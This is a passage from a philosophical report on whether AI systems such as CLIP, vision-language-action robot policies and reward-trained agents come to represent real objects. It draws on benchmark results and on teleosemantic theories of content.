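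People also think about Spider-Man, which is no reason to deny that they can think about real singers. Responding to a written name isn't a bad sign either, since the human neuron does the same. But people's ways of dealing with one another have a history in which it mattered that other people exist and Spider-Man does not. It is hard to find anything in CLIP's training that depended on this difference, except that different words tend to accompany real people and Spider-Man.

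CLIP can classify a picture by the words written on it instead of the object it shows. When OpenAI researchers placed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. OpenAI reports that handwritten labels in photographs often have the same effect. It also describes a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron, so CLIP uses the neuron to classify pictures.

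*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) explains that CLIP learns to rely on writing in pictures because some captions repeat it. The caption of a shop-front photograph, for example, often includes the shop's name. Reading the sign was a good way to find the right caption, whether or not the thing named was there. So when CLIP labels the meerkat "iPod", it is wrong about the animal but is doing something that lowered its error in training. "iPod" is arguably a reasonable caption for a picture with that word written across it eight times. Contrastive training may not be what matters here, because Goh and colleagues also examined an earlier version of CLIP with a language-modelling objective, and its features seemed fairly similar.

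On Neander's theory, CLIP could still have the function of detecting mugs if responding to mugs helped to explain why training kept the feature, and if responding to pictures was a means of responding to mugs. Most pictures of mugs come from mugs, but a picture that came from a poster lowered the error just as well. It therefore seems truer to say that there was selection *for* responding to pictures of mugs and only selection *of* responding to mugs. Millikan and Papineau would look at the part of CLIP that compares image vectors with text vectors, and that part has only ever needed a matching caption to succeed.

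### Recording a whole life

A photograph and a few words may provide too little information. In the April 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine providing as much as possible. In their thought experiment, scientists invent a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything that reaches a person's senses and every movement the person makes. Millions of people receive one at birth, so the recordings cover their whole lives, including every word they hear, say or write.

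Engineers then train a network, the S-model, on the recordings. An encoder divides each recording into clips of perhaps five seconds and turns each clip into a vector. The S-model receives the clips so far, predicts the next one and adjusts its parameters according to the error. Once trained, it can continue a snippet of somebody's life so that nobody could tell the result from a real recording.

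Coelho Mollo and Millière use the S-model to answer a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages without encountering the things they write about. Many readers conclude that a language model can't mean anything because it lacks senses. The S-model has data from every human sense, but like a language model it only learns to continue sequences that people produced, and it has never interacted with a mug. The recordings contain far more information about the structure of the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. In their view, connecting the word "mug" with how mugs look and feel connects some of the network's vectors with others, but doesn't explain how any of them came to be about mugs.

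That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a network represents mugs as soon as it has pictures to go with its words. However, the S-model has one advantage over CLIP, because its recordings include the results of what people did. Suppose a toddler reaches for the picture of a biscuit on a packet and touches only cardboard. If the S-model predicted the feel of a biscuit, its error for the next clip will be high. Given enough recordings like this, training will favour features that distinguish biscuits from pictures of biscuits, because reaching for one has different results from reaching for the other.

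The toddler did the reaching, and the S-model's predictions had no effect on what the toddler touched. The model succeeded when its predictions matched the recording. Every correction would have been the same if there had been no biscuits, only a perfect simulation of the signals that biscuits produce. On Neander's theory, the S-model could still have the function of detecting biscuits, because biscuits help to explain why the relevant features predicted the touches that followed. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, there is a serious obstacle to its having that function, because the success of the parts that use those features has only ever depended on the next clip.

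A person who could only watch, and never move, may well still represent biscuits, but that person's visual system would come from ancestors who did move, and who ate or went hungry as a result. Prediction alone would therefore not have produced the representation. The S-model shows that adding senses to a training history is a different change from adding consequences, and that a recording of other people's lives can supply much of the sensory input and a secondhand version of the consequences.

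### What visual mistakes can show

Experimenters can show a trained model an altered picture of a familiar thing and see whether its answers match the picture or the thing's usual appearance. Vo and colleagues did this in 2025 with pictures of animals with an extra leg, logos with an extra stripe, altered flags, chess positions with a piece missing or replaced, and boards with an added or missing row or column. For the animals, an image generator drew 91 familiar species and then added a leg to each, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

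The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05 per cent. They counted the legs correctly on 1 per cent of the three-legged birds and 2.5 per cent of the five-legged mammals. Overall, 75.7 per cent of their answers gave what is normally true of the subject instead of what the picture showed, such as two legs for a chicken. Writing the subject's name on the picture slightly lowered their accuracy.

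Training could produce this. Suppose one in a thousand captioned pictures of chickens shows a number of legs other than two. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "two" a probability of 0.999 has an average error of at most about 0.008, as long as it gives the remaining probability to the right alternative. Learning to count the legs could lower the error by at most that amount, so gradient descent would push the model only very weakly toward counting.

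But even when the model answered wrongly, its visual features might have registered the third leg, and later processing might then have given more weight to what the model had learned about chickens. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, although the legs and stripes stayed the same. So for many pictures, the model could find the right answer, but the background interfered. Vo and colleagues also found that an expectation can come from the picture itself. When all but one of the cells in a grid followed a pattern, models often described the odd cell as if it followed the pattern too.

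More recent models are much better at many visual tasks, and sometimes better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can track the positions of things when something in a scene moves. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 87.2 per cent. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the model was right 85.6 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

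People correctly answered 84 per cent of the questions whose answer the movement left unchanged, but only 68.5 per cent of those whose answer it changed. When a movement changed which things were nearer, people were right 54 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. Since people can make this mistake even though they evidently have states that represent how far away things are, a model's reliance on expectation is not enough to show that it lacks such states.

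Models still get some simple visual questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, some with images and some with text alone. One task was to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the tasks correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed on every attempt and on closely related versions of each task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

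The scores are far lower in *HumanSightBench* (2026), by Su, Lin and colleagues. The best of eight models, again GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 per cent of 2,876 questions in at least one of three attempts. It solved 83.4 per cent of the questions involving fine distinctions between images, but only 27.5 per cent of those involving counting. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it was included.

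These percentages don't measure how often models misperceive ordinary pictures, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that were too easy for models, and Kelly and colleagues built theirs from prompts that at least one of five models had already failed. The scores are more useful for comparing kinds of task, but they don't show why a model failed, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures of 24 models by cause, attributing 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to wrong inferences about what the picture doesn't directly show, and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. That suggests something common to how companies train these models, though it might only reflect what makes a picture hard.

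A model's successes and failures are both limited evidence about its function. A model that often miscounts mugs could still have the function of detecting them, just as the cautious monkeys' alarm still means "eagle" when a cloud sets it off. A regular pattern of mistakes is more informative, especially when researchers can trace it to the training data. Captions that repeat words visible in the image explain why a label reading "iPod" can make CLIP classify a meerkat as an iPod, and they are part of the history that gave CLIP's features whatever functions they have. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a network, one with such captions and one without, and check whether only the first makes the mistake.

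Better scores could not show that a model detects things beyond its pictures, because in all these tests the picture alone determines the right answer. In the extreme case of the three-legged chicken, "three" is correct even though an image generator drew the chicken and no such animal ever existed. A model could answer every such question correctly even if its features had only the function of registering what pictures show. To tell whether it also had the function of detecting chickens or mugs, we would need to know whether its training ever treated a picture of a real mug differently from an identical picture made without one.

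## What does a robot policy gain from copying demonstrations?

A robot that tries to grasp a mug in a photograph will fail, so the results of its attempts depend on whether the mug is real, unlike the results of matching pictures with captions. But a failed grasp can affect what a network's features are for only if it changes the network, and in many robots failed grasps never change the network.

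### A planner without feedback

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model to plan for a robot in a real kitchen. The robot had a set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, gives each skill a score:

score = Pr(description | instruction) × Pr(success | scene and skill).

The language model estimates how likely a skill's description is to be the next step in carrying out an instruction. A separate network, called a value function, estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill in the current scene. The robot carries out the skill with the highest combined score, and the process repeats until the best next step is "done".

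Suppose someone asks a robot for something to drink from. The language model gives "pick up the mug" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the glass" 0.3, regardless of what is in the kitchen. There is a glass in view but no mug, so the value function puts the chance of success at 0.1 for the mug and 0.8 for the glass. Multiplying the two numbers gives the mug a score of 0.06 and the glass 0.24, so the robot picks up the glass.

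Ahn and colleagues report that SayCan performed nearly twice as well with value functions as without them. However, the robot's actions never changed the language model's parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that the language model gains any content from the robot, since a model does not come to represent more things just because another part of the system moves. The value function is a better candidate for gaining content this way, because it learned from rewards. An attempt earned 1 if at least two of three people who watched a video of it agreed that the robot had done what it was told, and 0 otherwise.

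### What the imitation error depends on

A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself, without a separate set of skills. Early examples are RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and OpenVLA, which followed in 2024. In both cases, researchers took a model that had already learned from images and text and trained it further on recordings of robots. They divided the range of each movement into small intervals and gave each interval its own token, so that the model could output a movement in the same way as a sentence. The error has the same form as in text prediction:

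L = −(1/K) Σ log q(aₖ | image, instruction, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

where a₁ to a_K are the tokens for the movement that the demonstrator made.

Other models output the movement directly as numbers. Training them with the squared error (â − a)² from the beginning of this report can favor a movement that fails. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a mug. Half the demonstrators steer left around it, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A policy (a network that chooses a robot's actions) that always goes left has an average error of 2, because its squared error is 0 for half the demonstrations and 4 for the other half. A policy that always outputs 0 has an average error of only 1, so training favors it even though it drives the gripper into the bottle.

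Newer models avoid this with a method called flow matching. According to Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, the company Physical Intelligence uses it in π0 and π0.5, which attach a network for generating movements to a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. In a simple version of the method, the training program mixes the demonstrator's movement a with random noise ε,

m = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

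where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives m, t, the image and the instruction, and outputs a direction v. Its error is

L = |v − (a − ε)|².

After training, the robot's software starts from pure noise and follows these directions in a few small steps until it reaches a movement like those the demonstrators made. In the bottle example, this movement will usually go clearly left or clearly right.

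That makes collisions less likely, but only because the network copies the demonstrators better. None of the three errors depends on where the gripper or the mug ended up. During this kind of training, the network's outputs never move a robot, because the program only compares them with the recording.

### How success gets into the history

People who demonstrate a task usually succeed at it, and engineers tend to discard recordings of failures. To make training data for their RageVLA system, Singh and Kanjilal took human demonstrations in a simulator, rearranged the objects, adapted the movements to the new positions and ran the adapted movements. They kept only the recordings that passed the task's success check, which left 132,610 for training.

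Let r be 1 for a recording that ends in success and 0 for one that doesn't. Discarding the failures amounts to using the error

L = −Σ r · log q(a | image, instruction).

The simplest methods for learning from rewards adjust a network in almost the same way. The important difference is that the network chooses the action a itself, and r records how that action turned out. With demonstrations, the network instead learns from the results of actions that a person or a program chose.

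This gives imitation an advantage over CLIP on the correction test. Suppose a demonstrator mistakes a photograph of a mug for a real one and closes the gripper on paper. The engineers discard the recording, although they would have kept one that began with the same image and ended with a real mug in the gripper, so whether the mug was real has affected the training. But the network only has one fewer example to train on, and it learns nothing about what to do with photographs. It would learn more from a demonstrator who noticed the photograph and reached past it for the real mug, provided the two looked different in the images.

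Text also comes from people who perceive the world, so it bears what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the world's "imprint". Even the order of words often follows the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici". A robot recording bears a more precise imprint of the same kind. Someone can write "she put the mug on the shelf" anywhere, even if there is no such mug, but a demonstrator lifting a mug has to move the gripper to where the mug is at that moment. The recording also includes images of that mug. Engineers remove failed grasps from robot data, but they don't remove novels from text data for describing things that never existed.

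Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their paper that training a model through a robot's body plausibly gives it functions tied to physical success. In their 2026 comments, they apply this to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models. They say that training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help choose actions that produce a certain result in the world.

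The imitation error supports a weaker claim. During training, a feature brought the network's output closer to what a demonstrator did. The demonstrator's action produced the outcome in the world, possibly months earlier. Coelho Mollo and Millière say these models learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions, recorded movements and task descriptions. Their list does not include the results of the model's own attempts, though a company could add them by also training the model on rewards.

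The weaker claim may be enough for Neander, as with the robot whose supervisor checks its reports of mugs, because responding to mugs helped the network match demonstrators who moved towards them. The difficulty for Millikan and Papineau is that the parts of the network that turn features into movements may only have the function of matching the demonstrator. If the demonstrator had always stopped two centimetres short of the mug and nobody had filtered the recordings, those parts would have learned to do the same, with low error.

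One could reply that copying serves a further purpose. Children copy adults, presumably, because copied actions tended to work for their ancestors, and a child who copies somebody picking berries is not just trying to match arm movements. Engineers likewise use imitation because it produces robots that work, and they can drop a policy that doesn't. Ahn and colleagues found that their imitation-trained skills succeeded more often than the ones they had trained with rewards. Choosing policies by how well they work is selection by real outcomes, even if the imitation error doesn't measure those outcomes. This selection is fairly weak, though, because engineers choose between a few whole policies, while training on the imitation error adjusts every feature that affects the output many thousands of times.

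### Copying the wrong cause

A demonstrator's actions can correlate with many things that don't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and its error on the recordings is low. On the road it drives badly, because the light it relies on comes on only after it brakes. A copy trained with the dashboard masked responds to pedestrians instead and drives well.

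The error is so low because the driver rarely starts or stops braking. Suppose a recording has 400 frames and the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row. If the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before, a network that copies the light gets 398 frames right. It is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it stops, and the pedestrian who made the driver brake matters only to the first of those two frames.

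*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the mistake in terms of probability:

Pr(brake | light on) is close to 1, but Pr(brake | do(light on)) = Pr(brake).

Here "do" means switching the light on from outside, which doesn't make a driver more likely to brake. The recordings contain no such interference, so a network that captures the left-hand probability gets a lower imitation error.

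De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this input was better at predicting the demonstrator's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but it scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

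On a selected-effect theory, the braking feature has the function of detecting the dashboard light, so it performs its function correctly even when the car hits someone. This can happen even if every driver in the recordings stopped in time.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset to use. They either asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed, or let the policies act and compared their rewards. Both methods add information that the original recordings did not contain.

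### Moving the camera

Researchers can look for similar confusions in robot policies by changing one thing at a time. Many of them use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a carton of orange juice in a basket, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took models that had learned these tasks and altered the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the objects, the background and the sharpness of the images. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

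| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a later version | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

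Some of the changes were large, such as placing the camera up to twice as far away or moving it well around the scene. A person operating the robot could still cope with most of the changes, but π0 went from succeeding almost every time to failing five times out of six.

The pinhole formula x = f · X/Z suggests why. Suppose the focal length f is 500 pixels and a mug is Z = 1 metre in front of the camera and X = 10 centimetres to the right. The mug then appears x = 50 pixels right of the image's centre. If the camera never moves and the mug is always about that far away, "50 pixels right" and "10 centimetres right" predict the demonstrator's actions equally well. If the camera is then moved 10 centimetres to the right, the mug appears in the centre of the image, and a policy that relied on pixels will reach 10 centimetres to the left of it.

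A constancy mechanism for position would produce the same internal state for the same place on the table, wherever the camera was. Copying the demonstrations did not require one, because the camera stood still. Pixel position is therefore as good a candidate as real position for what a feature detects, as with Balthazar's population under constant light.

More varied training data can change this. Fei and colleagues used their automated methods to produce more than 20,000 successful recordings of more varied scenes, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with an altered camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with an altered starting pose. The further training still used an imitation error, so variation in the recordings was enough to make the policy much less dependent on a particular view.

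A robot can also miss a mug for reasons unrelated to how it detects the mug. People who put on prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, at first reach to the side of a mug even though they evidently see it. Similarly, a policy might detect the mug correctly from a new angle but convert this into the wrong arm movement. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its policy expresses movements relative to a local frame that depends on the current observation, instead of a frame fixed to the room. This helped most when the camera or the starting pose had changed, with success rates of 69.7 and 66.0 per cent. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be how policies turn what they detect into movement.

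Newer policies perform better overall on altered tasks, but they often still do much worse when the camera is altered. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 98.2 per cent of the time on the unchanged tasks and 87.8 per cent across all the altered ones, slightly ahead of π0.5, but 60.9 per cent with an altered camera. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 scored 94.92 per cent with altered lighting and 65.67 per cent with an altered camera. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one policy fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved.

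Fei and colleagues explain the good results with altered lighting by the camera on the robot's wrist, which gets such a close view that lighting matters less. The results may therefore not show that these policies have a constancy mechanism for surfaces. When the main camera was blacked out and the wrist camera left on, three policies still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time. With both cameras black, policies almost always failed. When the lighting changed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 27 percentage points without a wrist camera and by 11 with one. The wrist camera also moves towards each object the robot grasps, so even repetitive demonstrations show the same object at many apparent sizes.

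### Moving the mug

In the original LIBERO demonstrations, the objects for a given task are almost always in the same places. A policy can therefore achieve a low error by learning a path for the arm to follow. If the policy also has a feature for the object's position, that feature need not affect how the arm moves, and it would fail the use test if it didn't.

Fei and colleagues found signs of this. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to several policies, but moving the object the robot was supposed to pick up reduced their success considerably. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) includes a harsher test, in which objects swap places. Models that had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time nearly always failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. According to Singh and Kanjilal, OpenVLA solved none of these tests but still scored 0.52 on LIBERO-PRO overall, because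 other parts of the benchmark do not change the layout or the task.

The instruction can also have little effect on what a policy does. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and it succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both, success fell almost to zero, and policies often still picked up the original object. The high scores for reworded instructions in the table are therefore poor evidence that the policies follow instructions. But some of the failures on changed tasks may come from the test itself. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the published scores depend on which instruction the policy received. An independent test of π0.5 with the correct instructions averaged 0.26 on these tasks, compared with the official figure of 0.01.

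RageVLA's training data removed the fixed layout. When Singh and Kanjilal moved an object, they moved the demonstrator's gripper along with it. If we ignore rotation, the rule is

new gripper position = old gripper position + (new object position − old object position).

If the carton is moved 20 centimetres to the left, the demonstrator's whole grasping motion moves 20 centimetres to the left too. No single path fits demonstrations with the carton in different places, so a network can match the demonstrator only by using information about where the carton is. RageVLA scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier model of its kind.

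Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA uses this information. Part of the system converts the main camera's image into a list of objects and their positions, which the policy receives along with other inputs. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images unchanged, success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. When they instead moved the target itself by 28 centimetres in the simulator, the robot still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts. The policy therefore passes the use test for position. It learned to use position because the demonstrator's movement varied with the object's position during training.

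This is the best evidence here that imitation can select for using information about an object's location, but it is weaker evidence that imitation can produce the detector. Singh and Kanjilal trained the object detector separately, using the true positions from the simulator as labels, so its training errors depended on where the objects were and not on what any demonstrator did.

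## What changes when an agent is rewarded for outcomes?

RageVLA learned to use an object's position by copying demonstrators, so its own failed grasps did not change it. With an outcome reward, failed grasps can change the system. If a robot reaches for a photograph of a mug and grasps nothing, training can make that reach less likely, even if the camera recorded exactly what it would have for a real mug.

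### The same picture with different rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the state of the world from what the agent observes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets out a version in which the world is in some state s, and the agent receives only an observation o, which depends on s. The agent then chooses an action a, which helps determine the next state, and earns a reward R(s, a), which can depend on both the state and the action. For a robot at a table, s includes what is on the table, and o is a grid of pixel values.

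A policy can only use what the agent receives, so it gives each action a probability π(a | o). If each trial consists of a single action, the average reward is

J = Σ Pr(s) · Pr(o | s) · π(a | o) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states, observations and actions. A program can calculate CLIP's error or an imitation error from recordings alone, but J depends on what was on the table.

A simple way of learning from rewards is to replace each weight w after a trial with

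w + η · R(s, a) · d log π(a | o)/dw,

where η is the step size, as before. The derivative depends only on the network, the observation and the action. Suppose a robot earns 1 for lifting a block and loses 0.5 for grasping at nothing. In one trial it grasps at a block, in another at a printed photograph of the block, and the pixel values happen to be identical. If the weights are the same at the start of both trials, the derivative is the same too. But the trial with the block moves the weights in the direction that makes grasping more likely, while the trial with the photograph moves them half as far the opposite way. The difference comes entirely from what was on the table.

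Outcome reward therefore passes even the strict form of the correction test, because the correction can change when the thing changes, even if the robot's input stays the same. This assumes that whatever measures the outcome, such as a sensor in the gripper, is accurate.

If the block and the photograph always look identical, the network can't learn to grasp only the block. But it can learn whether grasping at that picture is worthwhile. If a fraction p of such pictures come from blocks, the average reward for grasping is

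p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5,

which is positive when p is more than a third. When four in five of the pictures come from blocks, grasping earns 0.7 on average. When only one in ten do, it loses 0.35, and training will teach the robot to leave them alone. The pictures are the same in both cases, so the robot's response to them depends on what has usually caused them.

### Blocks, lamps and photographs

Rewards can also favour one way of keeping track of blocks over another. Suppose 40 per cent of trials have a block in daylight, which produces pixel pattern A, and 20 per cent have a block in lamplight, which produces pattern B. Another 10 per cent have the photograph, which also produces A, and in the remaining 30 per cent the table is empty. Doing nothing earns 0.

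A robot that grasps whenever it receives A lifts a block in 40 per cent of trials and closes on paper in 10 per cent, so its average reward is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If it grasps whenever it receives A or B, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. If it could grasp only at real blocks, its average reward would be 0.60.

If the photographs are removed, leaving the table empty in those trials, grasping at A or B now earns 0.60, the same as grasping only at real blocks.

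Finally, suppose the network has to label scenes instead of grasping, and the captions also call the photograph "a block". A network that applies the label whenever it receives A or B is always right, while one that applies it only to real blocks is wrong on the 10 per cent of trials that show the photograph.

| Rule for grasping, or for the label "a block" | Reward with photographs | Reward without photographs | Labels that match the captions |
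|---|---|---|---|
| When the pattern is A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 80% |
| When the pattern is A or B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 100% |
| When there is a real block | 0.60 | 0.60 | 90% |

Training on captions penalises the discrimination that the grasping reward favours. This is a simple numerical version of the problem with CLIP and the poster of a mug. But both kinds of training favour the rule "A or B" over the rule "A", so both push the network towards responding the same way to a block in different lights.

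The advantage of grasping only at real blocks is small, though, at half the proportion of trials with photographs, or 0.05 here. If photographs turned up in one trial in a thousand, it would be 0.0005, and training might never produce a feature that distinguishes blocks from photographs. Robots in kitchens and factories presumably meet few lifelike photographs of the things they handle. An outcome reward lets the difference between a thing and its picture affect training, but whether it does depends on how often the agent encounters pictures it could mistake for things.

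### A richer rule about the signal

To grasp only at real blocks, the robot needs information that distinguishes them from photographs. Suppose its camera looks straight down from 50 centimetres above the table, has a focal length of 500 pixels, and moves 2 centimetres sideways before each decision. The tabletop shifts in the image by 500 × 2/50 = 20 pixels, by the pinhole formula. The top of a block 5 centimetres tall is closer to the camera, so it shifts by 500 × 2/45, or about 22 pixels. A block in a photograph lying flat on the table shifts by 20 pixels, like the tabletop.

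A robot that learns to use this cue will get an average reward of 0.60. We could describe it equally well as grasping when there is a block or as grasping when it receives A or B and the middle of the pattern shifts further than the surroundings. Both descriptions pick out the same trials, so they have the same average reward. Some rule about the signals will always describe a policy, just as the mug feature's activity was a function of the pixel values. An experimenter could glue a hollow paper block to the table, which would produce the same shift in the pattern as a real block but wouldn't lift. Training might then favour a policy that uses a further cue, but some rule about the signals would describe that policy too. Reward alone therefore doesn't solve the distality problem.

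Rewarding the robot for outcomes does give the theories more grounds for saying what it represents. Millikan and Papineau would ask what else had to be in place, once the robot had started to grasp, for it to lift something. There had to be a block, and the extra 2 pixels of movement mattered only as a sign of it. On their theories, then, the feature that triggers the grasp represents a block, or at least something that the robot can lift. They could say the same about the version without photographs, since the robot's success depended on blocks there too. Shea would reach a similar conclusion, because feedback stabilised the outcome of lifting a block, the robot achieves that outcome in two kinds of light, and the block explains its success more directly than the patterns do.

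On Neander's theory, responding to the patterns was a means of responding to blocks. That claim was doubtful for CLIP, but the photograph lowered the robot's reward, so selection *for* responding to blocks is much clearer in the robot's case. Schulte can point out that two different patterns lead to the same state and that the block is their common cause. But two patterns form a very short disjunction, so Schulte's case would be stronger if the robot had worked in every sort of light.

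On Dretske's 1988 account, the question remains about as unresolved for the robot as it was for the pigeon and the lamp. The robot's training helps his 1986 argument more. That argument needed some further fact to connect the kangaroo rat's growing list of cues with snakes, and the robot's history contains a similar fact about its own cues. Training added the depth cue to the robot's list because grasps made without it sometimes closed on paper. A cue that merely accompanied A would not have helped, since the photograph also produced A. But the argument is still hard to apply once the robot has stopped learning.

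None of this settles which property of the block the feature represents. A wooden ball of the same size might have earned the same reward, in which case the feature may represent things that the gripper can lift, whatever their shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that an artificial system's contents may not match human concepts at all, because a model can track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control. Representing the block as something the gripper can lift would seem odd to us, but the feature would still represent something on the table.

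### Does a state concern the block or the reward?

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) give a reason to doubt that rewards lead to detectors of any kind. They are answering radical enactivists, philosophers who think that someone can chase and catch a leaf in the wind without representing it. A companion paper, *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022), likewise argues that reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, provides a way to understand action control in terms of representations.

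Rusanen and colleagues think that philosophers on both sides have paid too much attention to the frog, whose fly detector responds to something that is already there. In their view, the representations in reinforcement learning are about what might happen. A value estimate represents how much reward to expect from now on, and a forward model predicts how the agent's situation will develop if it takes a certain action. Nothing in the outside world triggers these states the way a fly triggers the frog's detector, and they succeed when the agent gets more reward, not when they describe the world correctly. Rusanen and colleagues quote the developers of one algorithm as saying that nothing requires its hidden states to match the true state of the environment.

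If all the states of a reward-trained network were like this, it might have the function of estimating rewards and no function of detecting blocks. But in the block example, grasping is worth 1 when there is a block and −0.5 when there is a photograph, so the network can estimate both correctly only if some earlier activity differs between the two cases. The part that estimates value is then a consumer of that activity, much as the tongue mechanism is a consumer of the frog's signal.

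Rusanen and colleagues accept that a robot hand picking up a leaf must take into account the leaf's location, size and distance, and that a control system can use sensor information about such things. They add that feedback from the world may only change an algorithm's parameters, without representing anything. This seems right about the feedback, but the features it helped to shape could still represent something.

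They also argue that "the environment" in reinforcement learning is a formal, synthetic stand-in for the physical world. They say that a forward model represents this synthetic environment, and that it doesn't follow that the model represents the physical world, even if the synthetic environment does. This argument fits a program that plans its moves inside a model its programmers wrote. It fits the block robot less well, because the state s in R(s, a) is the actual table and whatever is on it, and the training program can make its corrections without a formal copy of the table.

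Forward models may affect what sort of agent a system is more than whether it can detect things. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can do something one could reasonably call acting for reasons. The block robot makes one decision per trial, so it never needs to search ahead, but its reward still depends on the block.

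### Maps in agents that cannot see

Sometimes an agent's current observation does not include the thing that matters. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to find their way through simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. In each trial an agent received the position of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its starting point, and sensor readings of how far it had moved and turned. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. The agent's network had a general-purpose memory, and nothing in its design or rewards referred to maps.

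The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in. Their paths scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, where 100 means always succeeding by the shortest route. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent on the same scale, even though it was always given the shorter direction around the wall.

The agents had no sensor for collisions, but an unusual change in position after a step forward is a good sign of one. Wijmans and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from an agent's memory whether its last action had led to a collision. It was right 98 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent when it used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 units. They also limited how far back the memory could reach. With only the latest observation, the agents almost always failed, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered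 about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what was in the memory by copying it at the end of a journey into a second agent, which then made the same journey from the beginning. The second agent scored 85 per cent for efficiency. It took shortcuts and skipped the first agent's detours, and it did equally well when it travelled in the opposite direction. It scored about 13 percentage points lower with a blank memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory, including places the agent had not visited. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory.

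The transplants show that the memory contains usable information about the layout, though the second agent had to learn to use it. The experiments with shorter memories are better evidence that the original agents depended on information from long ago.

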